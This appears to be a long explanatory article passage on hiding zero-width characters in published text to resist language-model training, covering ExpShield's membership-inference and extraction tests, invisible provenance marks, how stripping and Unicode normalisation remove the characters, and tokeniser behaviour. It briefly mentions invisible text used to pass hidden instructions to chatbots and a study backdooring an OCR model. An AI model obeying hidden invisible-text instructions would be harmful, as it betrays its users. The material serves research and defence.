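Zero-width characters protected text better than hidden words in every column. On Patient data with GPT-2, the attacker's results were close to guessing. But GPT-2 was also used to choose the triggers for that test, so the protection was tailored to the model that trained on the data. On the Enron emails with OPT-350M, another small model, the attack still ranked a training text above an outside text 89 per cent of the time at *b* = 0.4. Only the heaviest treatment lowered this to 68 per cent.

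AUC averages over all texts, but an attacker may care more about the few he can identify with confidence. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured the share of training texts an attack finds when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. For the Enron emails, the share was 98.3 per cent without protection, 25.4 per cent with TP-OOV at *b* = 0.4 and 11.9 per cent at *b* = 1. Random guessing would find 1 per cent. For Llama 2 on Patient data, the share fell from 72.6 to 5.5 per cent at *b* = 1.

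They also tested the protection under conditions that favoured the attacker. They trained the models until the models slightly overfitted, which made unprotected texts easy to recognise. In some tests they assumed that the attacker had already trained the starting model on similar data, which makes it memorise the texts it is trained on next more strongly. With this prior training, the AUC for news articles was 0.998 without protection and 0.621 with TP-OOV at *b* = 1. On Patient data with GPT-2, it fell from 0.953 to 0.550. In the Patient test, every text protected at *b* = 0.4 had an exploitation below 0.5, so training on it shortened the attacker's search by a factor of at most about 1.6.

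Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, was the largest language model in these tests. At *b* = 0.4 it memorized the Patient conversations better than GPT-2 did. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in more than size. Still, hidden characters in exam questions have disrupted larger models less, and ExpShield has not been tested on a model like those that companies train in 2026. All the tests also used fine-tuning on modest collections of text. Most writers worry about pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large part of the web, and the protection may work differently there.

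### What the model learned anyway

Models still learned something from protected text. In one run, four fifths of the training texts were protected with TP-OOV at *b* = 1, and fine-tuning lowered the average loss on those texts from 4.22 to 4.02. Without protection, fine-tuning lowered it to 3.59. In the protected run, the loss on similar texts that the model had never seen fell from 4.18 to 3.90. The model therefore improved no more on the protected texts than on unseen ones, as one would expect if it had learned the general style of the collection but not the particular wording.

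Liu and colleagues also measured how protection affects the company's model. They compared models trained on protected texts with models trained without those texts. When 5 per cent of the Patient data was protected, perplexity on unseen text (a measure of error that rises with the average loss) was 0.26 points higher than for a model trained on the full, unprotected collection. When those texts were left out instead, it was 0.17 points higher. At 80 per cent, the increases were 10.9 points with protection and 8.6 without the texts. For the company, a protected text was thus slightly worse than no text, but the damage was small as long as few people used ExpShield.

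If many people protected their texts, those who did not would be a little worse off. When 80 per cent of the texts were protected, the rest became more exposed than before because they stood out. When 5 per cent were protected, the unprotected texts were slightly safer than usual.

### Can someone get the text out?

Recognising a text is easier than extracting it, since the attacker in a membership test already has the words. For the extraction tests, Liu and colleagues let the model continue a text up to 100,000 times, choosing each token from the ten that it considered most likely, and calculated the chance that it would produce a protected passage of 10 or 20 tokens at least once. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* independent attempts is

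$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a passage appears on average once in a million attempts, 100,000 attempts have about a 9.5 per cent chance of producing it at least once. Rare events therefore matter when an attacker can query a model cheaply.

TP-OOV lowered the risk at every number of attempts, for both passage lengths and whether 10, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts were protected. It worked best for the passages of 10 tokens. When 80 per cent of the texts were protected and the attacker made fewer than 100 attempts, the trained model was no more useful to an attacker than plain GPT-2. The most vulnerable 1 per cent of passages also became safer, but the model could still produce some of them. The protection worked less well when fewer texts in the collection had it, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overlap with unprotected text. It would therefore work less well for a single novelist among millions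 of unprotected writers.

This evidence has a gap specific to zero-width characters. ExpShield aims for a high loss on the original sequence of tokens, but a model might memorise the altered sequence, with "lang", the hidden space, "u" and "age" in order, and then print it. A reader would see the author's sentence word for word. Liu and colleagues recommend that chatbot operators filter invisible characters out of a model's input and output, and they argue that this helps the author because the decoy tokens then never come up in use. Filtering the output would also turn a recited copy of the altered text back into a clean copy of the original. It is uncertain whether models recite the altered sequence of TP-OOV texts, but work on hidden marks has shown that they can learn to reproduce long strings of invisible characters.

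### The trainer that ExpShield assumes

Liu and colleagues divide the people who collect training data into three types. The conservative trainer obeys instructions not to crawl a site, so writers need no protection from him. Liu and colleagues' scheme, ExpShield, is for the moderate trainer, who ignores such instructions but doesn't try to get round a protection. The aggressive trainer looks for the protection and removes it, and Liu and colleagues rate ExpShield's usefulness against him as "Limited". An earlier version of the paper had "N/A" instead.

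They defend the focus on the moderate trainer by arguing that misuse of data usually comes from negligence, and that a company that deliberately strips a protection takes on legal risk as well as computing costs. The legal argument has some force if a court treats stripping as evidence of intent. But it assumes that deleting a zero-width character is a recognisable act of circumvention. A company may delete these characters from everything it collects because they are untidy, and never learn that some were put there on purpose. The writer then loses the protection, as they would with an aggressive trainer.

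Liu and colleagues show that ordinary collection leaves the hidden material in place, since four popular programs for extracting text from web pages kept it in their demonstration. Programs that delete duplicate documents are also unlikely to remove it, because ExpShield varies its insertions from text to text.

They also tested the protection against a more determined trainer who filters out odd text. One filter measures perplexity, and the other compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. At a budget of about 0.1, both filters had trouble telling the protected texts from normal ones, so the texts stayed in the training data with their protection. At a large budget, the text may look so poor that a filter rejects the whole page, which suits an author who did not want a model to train on it.

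They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the protected texts and then continued training on clean new data, because earlier work had found that continued training could bring back forgotten secrets. Instead, the AUC for the protected texts fell from about 0.75 to 0.6 as the model trained on the new data.

None of these tests deletes zero-width characters from the text before training. A perplexity filter can misjudge whether a passage looks strange, but a program with a list of code points simply deletes every character on the list, which rejoins the split words. Liu and colleagues accept that thorough stripping is possible, but warn that it may make the trained model less robust. They also argue that some protection may survive an imperfect cleaning, since a budget of 0.01 still lowered the risk for the most exposed texts. That helps if the cleaning misses characters at random, but no protection remains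 if the list contains every character the writer used.

### What it costs the author

The burden on the author is modest. Finding the triggers with GPT-2 takes less than 2 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the demonstration page took about 2 per cent longer to load, averaged over ten trials. Liu and colleagues report that in-page search, word selection, highlighting and screen readers still work even if every word contains invisible characters, and that machine translation works for most words. An author can also use hidden characters on sites she doesn't control, such as forums, whereas page styling requires access to the site's code.

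Search engines are a bigger problem. Boucher and colleagues found in 2021 that hidden characters could stop Google from matching a phrase. Liu and colleagues suggest that site owners mark protected pages "noindex", an instruction that keeps a page out of search results. A company that publishes internal documents may not mind, but novelists who post a chapter to attract readers may lose more by disappearing from search than they gain from the protection. Thai and Khmer use zero-width characters to mark possible line breaks, so Liu and colleagues suggest hiding words with page styling instead, to avoid display problems. The versions with hidden words did less well in the tests and don't work on sites that the author doesn't control.

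### Hiding who wrote a text

Other writers may care more about protecting their anonymity than their text. Stylometry identifies authors by measurable habits, such as how often they use "of" and "but", how long their words are and which letter sequences they favour. In *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution*, Dilworth (2025) proposes disrupting these measurements with zero-width characters so that a dissident, for example, could post anonymously with less fear of being identified.

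The zero-width characters go inside words, because software that cleans up white space often checks only the gaps between words. A program that counts letter sequences would then find fragments separated by invisible characters. Dilworth compares this to Nightshade, since both make changes that people can't see but that mislead a machine. However, Nightshade teaches a model a false connection between a word and a picture, while the hidden characters only break up the real text without adding false content.

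Dilworth's early results are discouraging. A program compared an abstract by Eric Hughes, a campaigner for privacy through cryptography, with other writing by Hughes. It used Burrows' Delta, a score that is low when two texts probably have the same author, so the aim was to raise it. The untouched abstract scored 2.78. Hidden characters alone lowered the score to 2.36, and paraphrasing alone, the best of the seven treatments, lowered it to 2.58. Every treatment therefore made the abstract look more like Hughes's work. The results are not conclusive, because the experiment tested one short text and the comparison material included novels by Charles Dickens, which have little in common with a technical abstract. But they give an anonymous author no reason to rely on zero-width characters.

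Dilworth also lists two objections that apply more widely. Analysts can strip the characters before they measure anything, and hidden characters that nobody else uses may become a fingerprint. Such a fingerprint is a problem for someone trying to stay anonymous, but it can help an author show that a company used her work.

### Marks that show where a text has been

Companies that train language models seldom publish all their sources, so authors rarely know whether a model has used their work. Knowing can be worth a lot of money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its unauthorised use of about 500,000 books. A hidden mark may help an author prove that a company took a text, though it cannot stop the company from taking it.

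In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether ExpShield could also reveal that a model had trained on a protected text. Such a model should predict the inserted tokens better than other strings of the same kind, and on Patient data with GPT-2 the difference was far too large to be chance. The five versions tested hid ordinary tokens with page styling, so the experiment provides no evidence about zero-width characters. The method also requires the model's probabilities for individual tokens, which commercial services do not usually provide.

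The method in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* requires only the ability to enter a prompt and read the answer. Its marks consist entirely of invisible characters. The researchers found 130 characters that were invisible in their tests and dropped nine that affect writing direction, leaving 121. Single characters gave weak results in early trials, so the researchers grouped characters into "syllables" of four. Each mark has eight syllables, and the first five form the cue and the last three form the reply. The 12 characters in each reply allow at least 10²⁴ possible marks, enough to give every document in the world its own.

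The audit works like a password and countersign. The steps for a poem or a blog post are as follows.

1. The program cuts the document into two halves. It scatters the first four syllables of the cue through the first half, repeating them at regular intervals between the words.
2. In the second half it scatters the fifth syllable of the cue together with the three syllables of the reply.
3. The author publishes the document. If a company fine-tunes a model on it, the model sees the cue followed by the reply several times over.
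4. To check a suspect model, the author prompts it with the first half and the beginning of the second, up to the end of the cue. The prompt contains none of the reply.
5. A program deletes every visible character from the model's answer and searches what remains for the 12 characters of the reply, in the right order and with nothing between them.

Longer articles work the same way, with alternating sections of 200 words. The model's visible answer doesn't matter and may well be a mediocre continuation of the poem.

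### The chance of a false accusation

An author who accuses a company needs to know how often such a test would accuse an innocent one. This rate can be calculated from how the author gets the mark. A trusted body generates *K* candidate marks and gives them all to the author, who picks one at random to use and keeps the others unused. The body records the choice so that nobody can change it later. At the audit, the author tries every mark in the same documents and ranks them by how often the model produces their replies.

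If the model never trained on the documents, the chosen mark has no advantage over the unused ones, and any of them is equally likely to come first. The probability that the chosen mark lands among the top *k* is then at most

$$\frac{k}{K}$$

With 100 candidate marks, if only first place counts, an innocent company is accused in at most 1 per cent of cases. The author cannot improve the odds by choosing a convenient mark afterwards, because the choice is already on record. This limit holds however the model works, which is not true of tests that try to infer from a low loss that a model has seen a text.

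The researchers tested the method on Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B, two open models from 2023, with blog posts, poems and news articles. In most runs, about 40 of the 1,000 documents used for fine-tuning contained the mark. Unused marks never drew a reply in more than 100,000 prompts. The method detected the marks it had used in 29 of the 30 combinations of model, collection and mark.

The single failure occurred with Mistral and the news articles, for which an average prompt drew the right reply about 30 per cent of the time. If prompts were independent, the chance of missing a mark in all 40 articles would be about 10⁻²⁵, yet one of the five marks never appeared. Some marks evidently fail for reasons that affect every prompt at once, so using more prompts does not help. An author with a single mark cannot know in advance whether hers is one of them.

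The reply almost never appears when only a few documents are marked, but its frequency rises steeply as the number of marked documents grows. For blog posts, the rise came at about 40 marked documents for Llama and 60 for Mistral. An author with a long-running blog can supply that many, but someone who has published three short stories probably cannot. Adding unmarked documents did not make the replies steadily rarer, even when marked documents were only 0.25 per cent of the total, although the results varied a lot. With 50 different marks in a collection of 5,000 documents, replies became more frequent, so several authors could use the method without interfering with each other. An earlier method that marks texts with homoglyphs failed to detect its own marks in that setting.

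All of this concerns fine-tuning, mainly a common form that saves computation by training only a small set of added values. The researchers make no claim about pretraining, in which 40 marked poems would be lost among billions of documents. So a poet could use the method to find out whether a company had fine-tuned a poetry assistant on her work, but probably not whether a general chatbot had been pretrained on a copy from the web.

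### Whether the marks survive

The researchers then checked how many of the 130 invisible characters survive the usual stages between a page and a model. LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub kept all of them, though LinkedIn and Reddit sometimes stored them as written-out codes. PDF files kept at most 20, and only 2 in the common font Helvetica.

They also rebuilt the cleaning steps behind six public collections of training text: C4, CCNet, the Pile, RedPajama, Dolma and FineWeb. Five removed none of the characters. The Pile removed seven, including U+FEFF, the byte order mark. The zero-width space, joiner and non-joiner, which ExpShield uses, passed through all six. This is the best support for the idea of a moderate trainer, although private companies do not disclose their cleaning steps and may well do more. Some of the six pipelines may reject a marked document for poor quality, so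 the model would never train on it.

General attempts to disguise a text had mixed effects. The table shows the percentage of marks that remained detectable in 2,000 documents, compared with the earlier homoglyph method.

| Change to the text | Invisible marks | Homoglyph marks |
|---|---|---|
| All letters made lower case | 100 | 0 |
| Random typing errors (10% chance) | 100 | 0 |
| Synonyms for half the words | 99.9 | 90.7 |
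| Neighbouring words swapped (10% chance) | 99.7 | 1.2 |
| Tokens repeated or deleted (5% chance) | 58.4 | 0 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0 | 0 |
| Translation into another language and back | 0 | 0 |

Few companies would paraphrase a whole training collection just to remove marks, because doing so is expensive and tends to make the collection worse. It is also unnecessary, since anyone who knows about the method can, according to the researchers, defeat it by stripping zero-width characters or filtering suspicious Unicode.

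A company can also filter its chatbot's answers instead of its training data. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a text with each of the 130 characters, it returned only 32 of them, while DeepSeek and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, returned all of them. The 32 would still be enough for a smaller alphabet, but a filter that removed every invisible character would remove the reply even if the model had memorised it perfectly. Liu and colleagues recommend such a filter for safety.

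Stripping the characters can make the test miss a company that trained on the author's poems, but it cannot cause a false positive, so a positive result is still useful however much cleaning companies do. The author can learn very little from a negative result, because a model that never saw her poems and a model that trained on cleaned copies of them give the same answer.

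## How preprocessing removes zero-width characters

A zero-width character can affect a model only if it is still in the file when the tokeniser reads it. Anyone who collects text can delete these characters first with a few lines of code. ExpShield makes this easier because it lets the author add characters but never change the original ones, so deleting the additions restores the author's text exactly.

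### The program

The program reads the text one code point at a time and looks each one up in a set of unwanted code points. If the code point is in the set, the program drops it. Otherwise it copies it to the output. In the programming language Python, this looks as follows:

```python
HIDDEN = {0x200B, 0x200C, 0x200D, 0x2060, 0xFEFF}

def strip_hidden(text):
    kept = []
    for ch in text:
        if ord(ch) not in HIDDEN:
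            kept.append(ch)
    return "".join(kept)

strip_hidden("lang\u200Buage")    # gives "language"
```

The function `ord` returns a character's code point, and `\u200B` is the Python escape for the zero-width space. For the word in the last line, the loop reads nine code points: 6C, 61, 6E, 67, 200B, 75, 61, 67 and 65. Only the fifth is in the set, so the output is the eight letters of "language". GPT-2's tokeniser then produces the word's original token, 16129, instead of the four tokens it produced for the treated word.

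The program removes zero-width characters no matter how many there are. Boucher and colleagues give an example of a string that looks like "123" but has 100 characters, because 97 zero-width non-joiners follow the digits. Given this string, the program returns only the three digits.

The general rule is short. Let *S* be the set of unwanted code points, *x* the original text and *x* with the subscript δ the protected version. If *x* contains no member of *S*, and every character that the author added is a member of *S*, then

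$$\mathrm{strip}_S(x_\delta)=x$$

ExpShield carefully chooses where to insert zero-width characters, but a program that deletes every U+200B removes them wherever they are. A larger insertion budget doesn't help either, because the program removes 1,000 characters as completely as ten.

The collector should run the program after extracting the text from a web page. In the page's source code, an author can write the zero-width space as `&#8203;`, as Liu and colleagues do in one of their examples (8203 is the decimal form of 200B). This code consists of seven ordinary characters, none of them in the set, so the program would miss it. Extraction normally converts such codes into the characters they stand for, which the program can then remove.

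The same scan can also show which pages someone has treated. The length of the original text minus the length of the stripped text gives the number of hidden characters. LightShed needed a trained network to detect protection in a picture, but here subtraction is enough. Counting also catches the lightly protected texts that passed the perplexity and embedding filters in ExpShield's tests, because an English page seldom has dozens of zero-width spaces inside its words.

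A collector who finds a page protected with zero-width characters can either clean it or leave it out. Liu and colleagues encourage trainers who know about the protection to exclude the affected passages, or to train on them unchanged and filter out invisible characters when people use the model. Cleaning the page goes against its author's wishes, and leaving it out takes about the same effort.

### Choosing the characters to delete

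The program removes only the characters in its set, and the simplest set is a short list written by hand. *zerowidth*, a package for the programming language Go listed on pkg.go.dev, removes four characters: U+200B, U+200C, U+200D and U+FEFF. It does not remove the word joiner, U+2060, which is also invisible. Pajola and Conti identified 24 characters suitable for their attack.

An author can get past a short list by using hidden characters that aren't on it. Suppose ExpShield picks its hidden characters at random from a set of 24 that includes the four on the list. At a budget of 0.4, a page of 1,000 tokens receives about 400 hidden characters. The Go package would delete only about 67 of them, and the other 333 would still split words. But if the author uses only the zero-width space, non-joiner and joiner, which Liu and colleagues give as examples, the package removes them all.

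A programmer can also filter characters by their Unicode category instead of listing each code point by hand. Every character has a two-letter category, such as Ll for lower-case letters and Nd for decimal digits. All five characters in the program above are in Cf, the category for format characters, so in Python the test in the loop becomes `unicodedata.category(ch) != "Cf"`.

Category Cf leaves out some invisible characters and includes some visible ones. According to the Unicode Standard's *Implementation Guidelines*, variation selectors are combining marks, so a program that deletes only Cf characters misses all 256 of them. Zhuo and colleagues hid these characters in exam problems. Some Cf characters, such as the Arabic number sign (U+0600), always appear on the page, and deleting them removes something the author wrote.

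A third choice is to delete every character that has the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, which the Unicode Consortium lists in a data file. The list includes almost all format characters, all variation selectors and a few oddities, such as the Hangul fillers used in Korean text, but it excludes the visible format characters. It also covers some ranges in which many code points are still unassigned, such as the 4,096 from U+E0000 to U+E0FFF, so a program that uses the property will also delete invisible characters that later versions of Unicode add there.

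| Character | Go package | Category Cf | Default_Ignorable_Code_Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+200B, zero-width space | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| U+200C and U+200D, non-joiner and joiner | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| U+FEFF, byte order mark | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| U+2060, word joiner | Keeps | Deletes | Deletes |
| U+00AD, soft hyphen | Keeps | Deletes | Deletes |
| U+FE0F, a variation selector | Keeps | Keeps | Deletes |
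| U+3164, Hangul filler | Keeps | Keeps | Deletes |
| U+0600, Arabic number sign (visible) | Keeps | Deletes | Keeps |
| U+0008, backspace | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

The default-ignorable property is the best match for hidden characters, but the Unicode Consortium designed it for display. When a font has no shape for a character, software normally shows an empty box, but it should show nothing if the character is default-ignorable. UnicodeFYI, a reference site, says software should "silently discard" such characters when it does not support them, which could sound like permission to delete them from the file. The Unicode Standard's rule concerns only what appears on the screen. The standard also warns against blindly deleting code points that a program does not recognise, many of which have this property.

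The Unicode Standard has no official list of characters to delete. Even for searching and sorting, where software should ignore most format characters, the standard states that there is no single way to derive an exact list from the character properties, because the needs of different searches vary so much. A company that trains on English text can delete all format characters and lose little. In Persian, several Indic scripts and emoji, the joiners affect how text is displayed, so deleting them damages the text.

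Some programmers specify which characters to keep rather than which to remove. In Python, for example, `isprintable` returns false for every character in category Cf, so a program that keeps only printable characters and line breaks deletes all five zero-width characters, even if its author has never heard of them. It keeps variation selectors, which count as printable.

### Why ordinary clean-up often misses them

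Many programs trim text by deleting spaces from the beginning and end of a string, but this usually leaves zero-width spaces (U+200B) in place because most software doesn't count them as spaces. Nielsen (2014), in *String.prototype.trim removes U+200B from strings*, reported to the developers of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, that its trimming function was deleting them. The standard for JavaScript, the language of web pages, does not count U+200B as white space, so the developers treated the deletion as a bug and fixed it. Trimming would not remove the hidden character from "language" anyway, since it is in the middle of the word.

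People sometimes expect normalisation, another kind of clean-up, to remove hidden characters. Unicode can often store the same text in more than one way. The letter é can be one code point, U+00E9, or two, U+0065 for the e and U+0301 for the accent. Normalisation rewrites both as the same sequence, so a search for "café" finds either version. Of the four forms Unicode defines, NFC uses combined characters where they exist, and NFD splits them up. NFKC and NFKD do the same but also replace characters that are only variants of others, so the single character ﬁ becomes f followed by i, and a raised ² becomes an ordinary 2.

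NFKC leaves U+200B where it is. To produce this form, a program carries out three steps:

1. It replaces each character that has a decomposition in Unicode's data with the characters of that decomposition.
2. It puts accents and other combining marks into a standard order.
3. It joins letters and marks for which a combined character exists.

The zero-width space has no decomposition, is not a combining mark and does not combine with anything, so it passes through all three steps unchanged. The same is true of the joiners, the word joiner and the byte order mark. Normalising text to NFC or NFKC therefore does not remove the characters an author has hidden in it.

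A related operation, NFKC_Casefold, does remove zero-width characters. It applies NFKC, converts capitals to lowercase and deletes every character with the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, so "Lang" + U+200B + "uage" becomes "language". According to the Unicode Standard, programs can use it to compare identifiers, such as user names, so that two names differing only in a hidden character match. The deletion is separate from NFKC and case folding, so applying NFKC and then Python's own `casefold` function leaves the zero-width space in the text.

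NFKC_Casefold is a poor choice for training data. A model trained on its output would never see a capital letter and couldn't tell "Polish" from "polish". NFKC_Casefold also turns 2⁵ into 25, as plain NFKC does. A trainer can avoid these losses by deleting only the hidden characters.

A search engine can ignore characters when it compares text, without deleting them. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of weights for sorting and matching, and many format characters have weights that make software skip them by default. Liu and colleagues suggest that website owners who use ExpShield leave the inserted characters out of their own site's search, which requires the owners to remove or skip the same characters that they hope a trainer will keep.

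### What it costs to clean a terabyte

Liu and colleagues argue that thorough stripping would be a burden for a company. A program has to check every token, and a training collection can contain hundreds of billions of them. They describe the work as O(*T*), where *T* is the number of tokens, which means that the work grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Removing zero-width characters from a text of length *T* takes O(*T*) time, the same as copying the file, and any program that reads the whole text needs at least that much. A company that prepares training data already reads every character several times to extract the text from web pages, identify its language and look for duplicates, and again to produce tokens, so removing these characters adds little work.

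Hugging Face, which publishes a widely used library of tokenisers, advertises that the library needs less than 20 seconds for a gigabyte of text on a server's processor. A terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes, so tokenising it takes

$$1{,}000\times 20\ \text{s}=20{,}000\ \text{s}\approx 5.6\ \text{hours}$$

at most. At the usual rule of thumb of four bytes of English per token, a terabyte is about 250 billion tokens, which is within the range that Liu and colleagues have in mind. If the server costs three dollars an hour, the whole run costs less than 17 dollars.

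Stripping is simpler than tokenising, so a well-written program should take less time than this. The Unicode Standard describes a fast two-stage table for looking up characters. The first stage has 256 entries, one for each possible value of the code point's upper byte. Each entry points to a block of 256 values, one for each value of the lower byte. For U+200B, the program looks up entry 20, then entry 0B in that block, which tells it to drop the character. For the letter l, U+006C, it looks up entry 00, then entry 6C, which tells it to keep the character. Characters above U+FFFF need a slightly different arrangement. An optimised lookup uses no tests or branches and is almost as fast as reading a single value from a list.

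Even a badly written program would be fast enough. If the Python loop above processed only 10 megabytes per second, it would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to clean a terabyte. Since each document can be cleaned separately, 64 copies of the program running in parallel on one large server would finish in about 26 minutes.

A program can also search the raw bytes without decoding them. In UTF-8, the zero-width space is always E2 80 8B, and that sequence cannot arise from the end of one character and the beginning of the next. The program must compare all three bytes because the curly apostrophe, E2 80 99, starts with the same two.

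By a common estimate, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. Llama 2 7B, the largest language model in ExpShield's tests, has 7 billion parameters, so training it takes about 42 billion operations per token. Stripping zero-width characters from the same token takes eight lookups, assuming four characters per token and two lookups per character. The added computation that Liu and colleagues describe is real but much too small to affect a company's decision.

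Liu and colleagues warn that thorough stripping may make a model less robust. They cite a guide to how the age, quality and toxicity of training data affect a model, and a paper on whether developers need to filter out random noise. Neither title concerns deleting invisible characters from documents that stay in the collection. The warning is plausible in one respect, since a model trained without zero-width spaces may handle one badly when a user pastes it into a prompt. But a company can prevent this by running the same stripping program on its users' prompts.

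ExpShield's other insertions are harder to remove. When an author hides ordinary words with page styling, the extracted text contains them as normal letters, so a list of code points can't separate the hidden words from the visible ones. Liu and colleagues note that removing hidden words takes more work per token and concede that invisible characters need less checking.

### What tokenisers and data pipelines do

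Whether hidden characters reach a model depends partly on its tokeniser. The cleaning function in Google's code for BERT was written to tidy text, but it works much like the program above. It drops every character in category Cc (control characters) or Cf, except tabs and line breaks, which it turns into spaces. This removes all five zero-width characters. The version of BERT that ignores capitals also removes accents by deleting combining marks (category Mn), which include the variation selectors.

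GPT-2's tokeniser does no cleaning. OpenAI designed it so that its tokens decode to exactly the original text, including any hidden characters. OpenAI's newer tokenisers work the same way. Hidden characters reach these models unless someone removes them before tokenisation.

SentencePiece, a Google tokenising program that many language models use, normalises text by default with a version of NFKC that includes extra rules from machine translation. One of those rules replaces U+200B with an ordinary space. The program also merges neighbouring spaces into one, so a zero-width space next to a normal space disappears. Inside a word, the ordinary space remains, and "lang" + U+200B + "uage" becomes "lang uage". The word is still broken, so an author who wanted to keep a model from learning "language" at that point has partly succeeded. If developers switch the rules off, SentencePiece leaves U+200B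 in place.

Cleaning libraries vary too. The best known is ftfy ("fixes text for you"), a Python library that repairs text garbled by a wrong encoding, such as turning "donâ€™t" back into "don't". By default, it also deletes certain control characters, including U+FEFF and six outdated formatting controls from U+206A to U+206F, and converts the text to NFC. It leaves U+200B alone, and it keeps the joiners on purpose because some scripts need them. A company that runs ftfy over its data may believe it has cleaned up stray Unicode, while nearly all of ExpShield's insertions remain.

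Of the six public training collections in the invisible-mark audit, only the Pile removed any of the characters. It removed seven, including the byte order mark (U+FEFF). The byte order mark and the six outdated controls on ftfy's list also total seven, so the Pile may well have used ftfy or a similar list. The documented steps for FineWeb and Dolma mostly filter whole documents by language, quality and duplication, though they also mask personal details such as email addresses. None of these steps involves looking for hidden characters inside words.

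The four scraping tools that Liu and colleagues tried also kept the inserted material at an earlier stage, when text is extracted from a web page. The test used only one made-up page, but the result agrees with how such tools work. Beautiful Soup, a standard one, removes markup, converts codes such as `&#8203;` into characters, and keeps page elements that styling hides from the reader. Together, the two tests show that a zero-width space can pass from a web page through extraction and public cleaning pipelines into a tokeniser like GPT-2's.

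The protection therefore works in these cases because nobody has added the few lines of code that would remove the characters, and a company could add them at any time. It could also clean old data, since collectors often keep the text they gather and process it again for each new model. The protection on a chapter published in 2025 thus depends on what every later trainer does with the stored copy. The public collections also reveal little about companies that don't publish their methods. Some of these companies have a strong reason to strip hidden characters, because attackers can use invisible text to pass instructions to a chatbot.

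Operators of other systems have dealt with the problem for longer. According to Boucher and colleagues, the developers of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, discussed zero-width characters in 2018 because they appeared in emails that threatened to publish sexual material unless the recipient paid. Google may have changed its search too, since Boucher and colleagues specify that they got their empty page of results before they reported the weakness.

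### Remedies for other hidden changes

Boucher and colleagues examined remedies for their four classes of hidden change: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions. They recommend that developers of language-processing systems clean incoming text as carefully as other software developers do. Their remedy for invisible characters is to discard them before tokenisation, as the program above does.

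Homoglyphs require a character mapping, a table that replaces each look-alike with its usual counterpart. In one example, Google Translate turned "paypal" into "PayPal" when translating from English into Russian, but with a Cyrillic а in place of the first Latin a, it produced "папа", the Russian for "dad". A table that maps Cyrillic а to Latin a would restore the original word, but it would also damage genuine Russian text. Look-alikes are not always interchangeable, either. The Unicode Standard gives the example of Latin B and Greek Β, which look the same but have different lowercase letters, b and β. A program has to identify the text's language before it applies the table.

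Deleting a hidden character that reorders text can make the text worse. The altered sentence displays as "Send money to account 1234" but stores the digits as 4321 after the control character U+202E. A program that strips category Cf removes U+202E and leaves 4321, a number the sender never saw. To recover the visible text, a program must apply Unicode's rules for text direction and store the characters in the order they appear.

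Deletion characters, such as backspaces, need similar care. If a program removes only the backspaces from the altered "You are a coward and a fool", it produces "You akre aq Acoward and a fovJol." It must also remove the letter before each backspace to recover the sentence that people read.

### Reading the text from a picture

Optical character recognition, or OCR, can deal with all four classes in one procedure. OCR programs identify the letters in an image, for instance in a scanned book. As a form of preprocessing, it works in three steps:

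1. A program draws the text with a font, as a browser would.
2. An OCR program reads the resulting picture and produces new code points.
3. The tokeniser receives the new text, and the old file plays no further part.

A zero-width space has no shape, so it doesn't appear in the picture or the new text. The picture of the payment sentence shows 1234, and the OCR program stores the digits in that order. If the file had a Cyrillic а in an English word, the picture shows what looks like an ordinary a, and the OCR program will usually output the Latin letter. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which hidden characters to look for, because the method keeps only what people can see.

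However, OCR costs around 100 to 300 times as much as extracting text from a page's code, according to Liu and colleagues. At that ratio, a job that takes one day by extraction would take three to ten months by OCR. A terabyte of English text would fill more than 300 million pages of 3,000 characters each. Liu and colleagues observe that the makers of large language models use extraction for web pages, and think cost and accuracy are the likely reasons.

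OCR can introduce errors into text that had none. A very good OCR program might get 99.9 per cent of characters right. In a 90,000-word novel, which has about 500,000 characters, it would still get about 500 wrong. A program that strips zero-width characters makes no errors of this kind in English. It is also faster, so it is better than OCR for a company that only wants to remove those characters.

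An attacker can also target the OCR program itself. *When Vision Fails* (2023), a follow-up to the work of Boucher and colleagues, examined diacritics, the small marks above or below letters. It describes them as often barely more noticeable than invisible changes, yet they make OCR considerably less accurate. An author could use them in the same way, although a reader who looks closely would see specks around the letters.

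OCR can even add zero-width characters to text. *Invisible Threats* (2023) studies how to plant a backdoor in an OCR program, that is, a hidden response that only a secret trigger sets off. The trigger is a small patch in the image. When the patch is present, the program still reads the visible letters correctly but adds invisible characters to its output. The text looks normal on screen, but the next program receives broken words. A company that uses someone else's OCR program therefore has reason to strip zero-width characters from that program's output too.

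Boucher and colleagues caution that an application's requirements or limited resources can rule out some of these remedies. A translation service for many languages can't delete every joiner, and a filter that handles millions of messages an hour may lack the computing power for OCR. Neither restriction helps a novelist much if the company collecting her English chapter prepares each language separately, because it can delete a long list of characters from English text and a shorter list from Persian.

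## What removal damages and what it misses

Deleting every zero-width character is safe in an English novel, but it misspells words in Persian, breaks up groups of letters in several South Asian scripts and splits some emoji into separate ones. A more careful filter keeps the zero-width characters that a text needs, but it may also keep some that an author has hidden.

### Words and emoji that need a joiner

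Persian uses the Arabic script, in which most letters connect to their neighbours. The non-joiner, U+200C, prevents a connection inside a word, and Persian needs it for many prefixes, suffixes and compounds. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), the Unicode Consortium's standard for detecting misleading names and other security problems, includes a six-letter word that means "a letter" when U+200C is between its fourth and fifth letters and "names" when it is not. Deleting U+200C therefore turns one correct word into another, and nothing in the cleaned file shows that a character is missing.

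Other Persian words remain readable but become misspelled. The word for "I want" has a non-joiner after its prefix, and deleting the non-joiner joins the prefix to the verb. Replacing it with an ordinary space splits the word in two.

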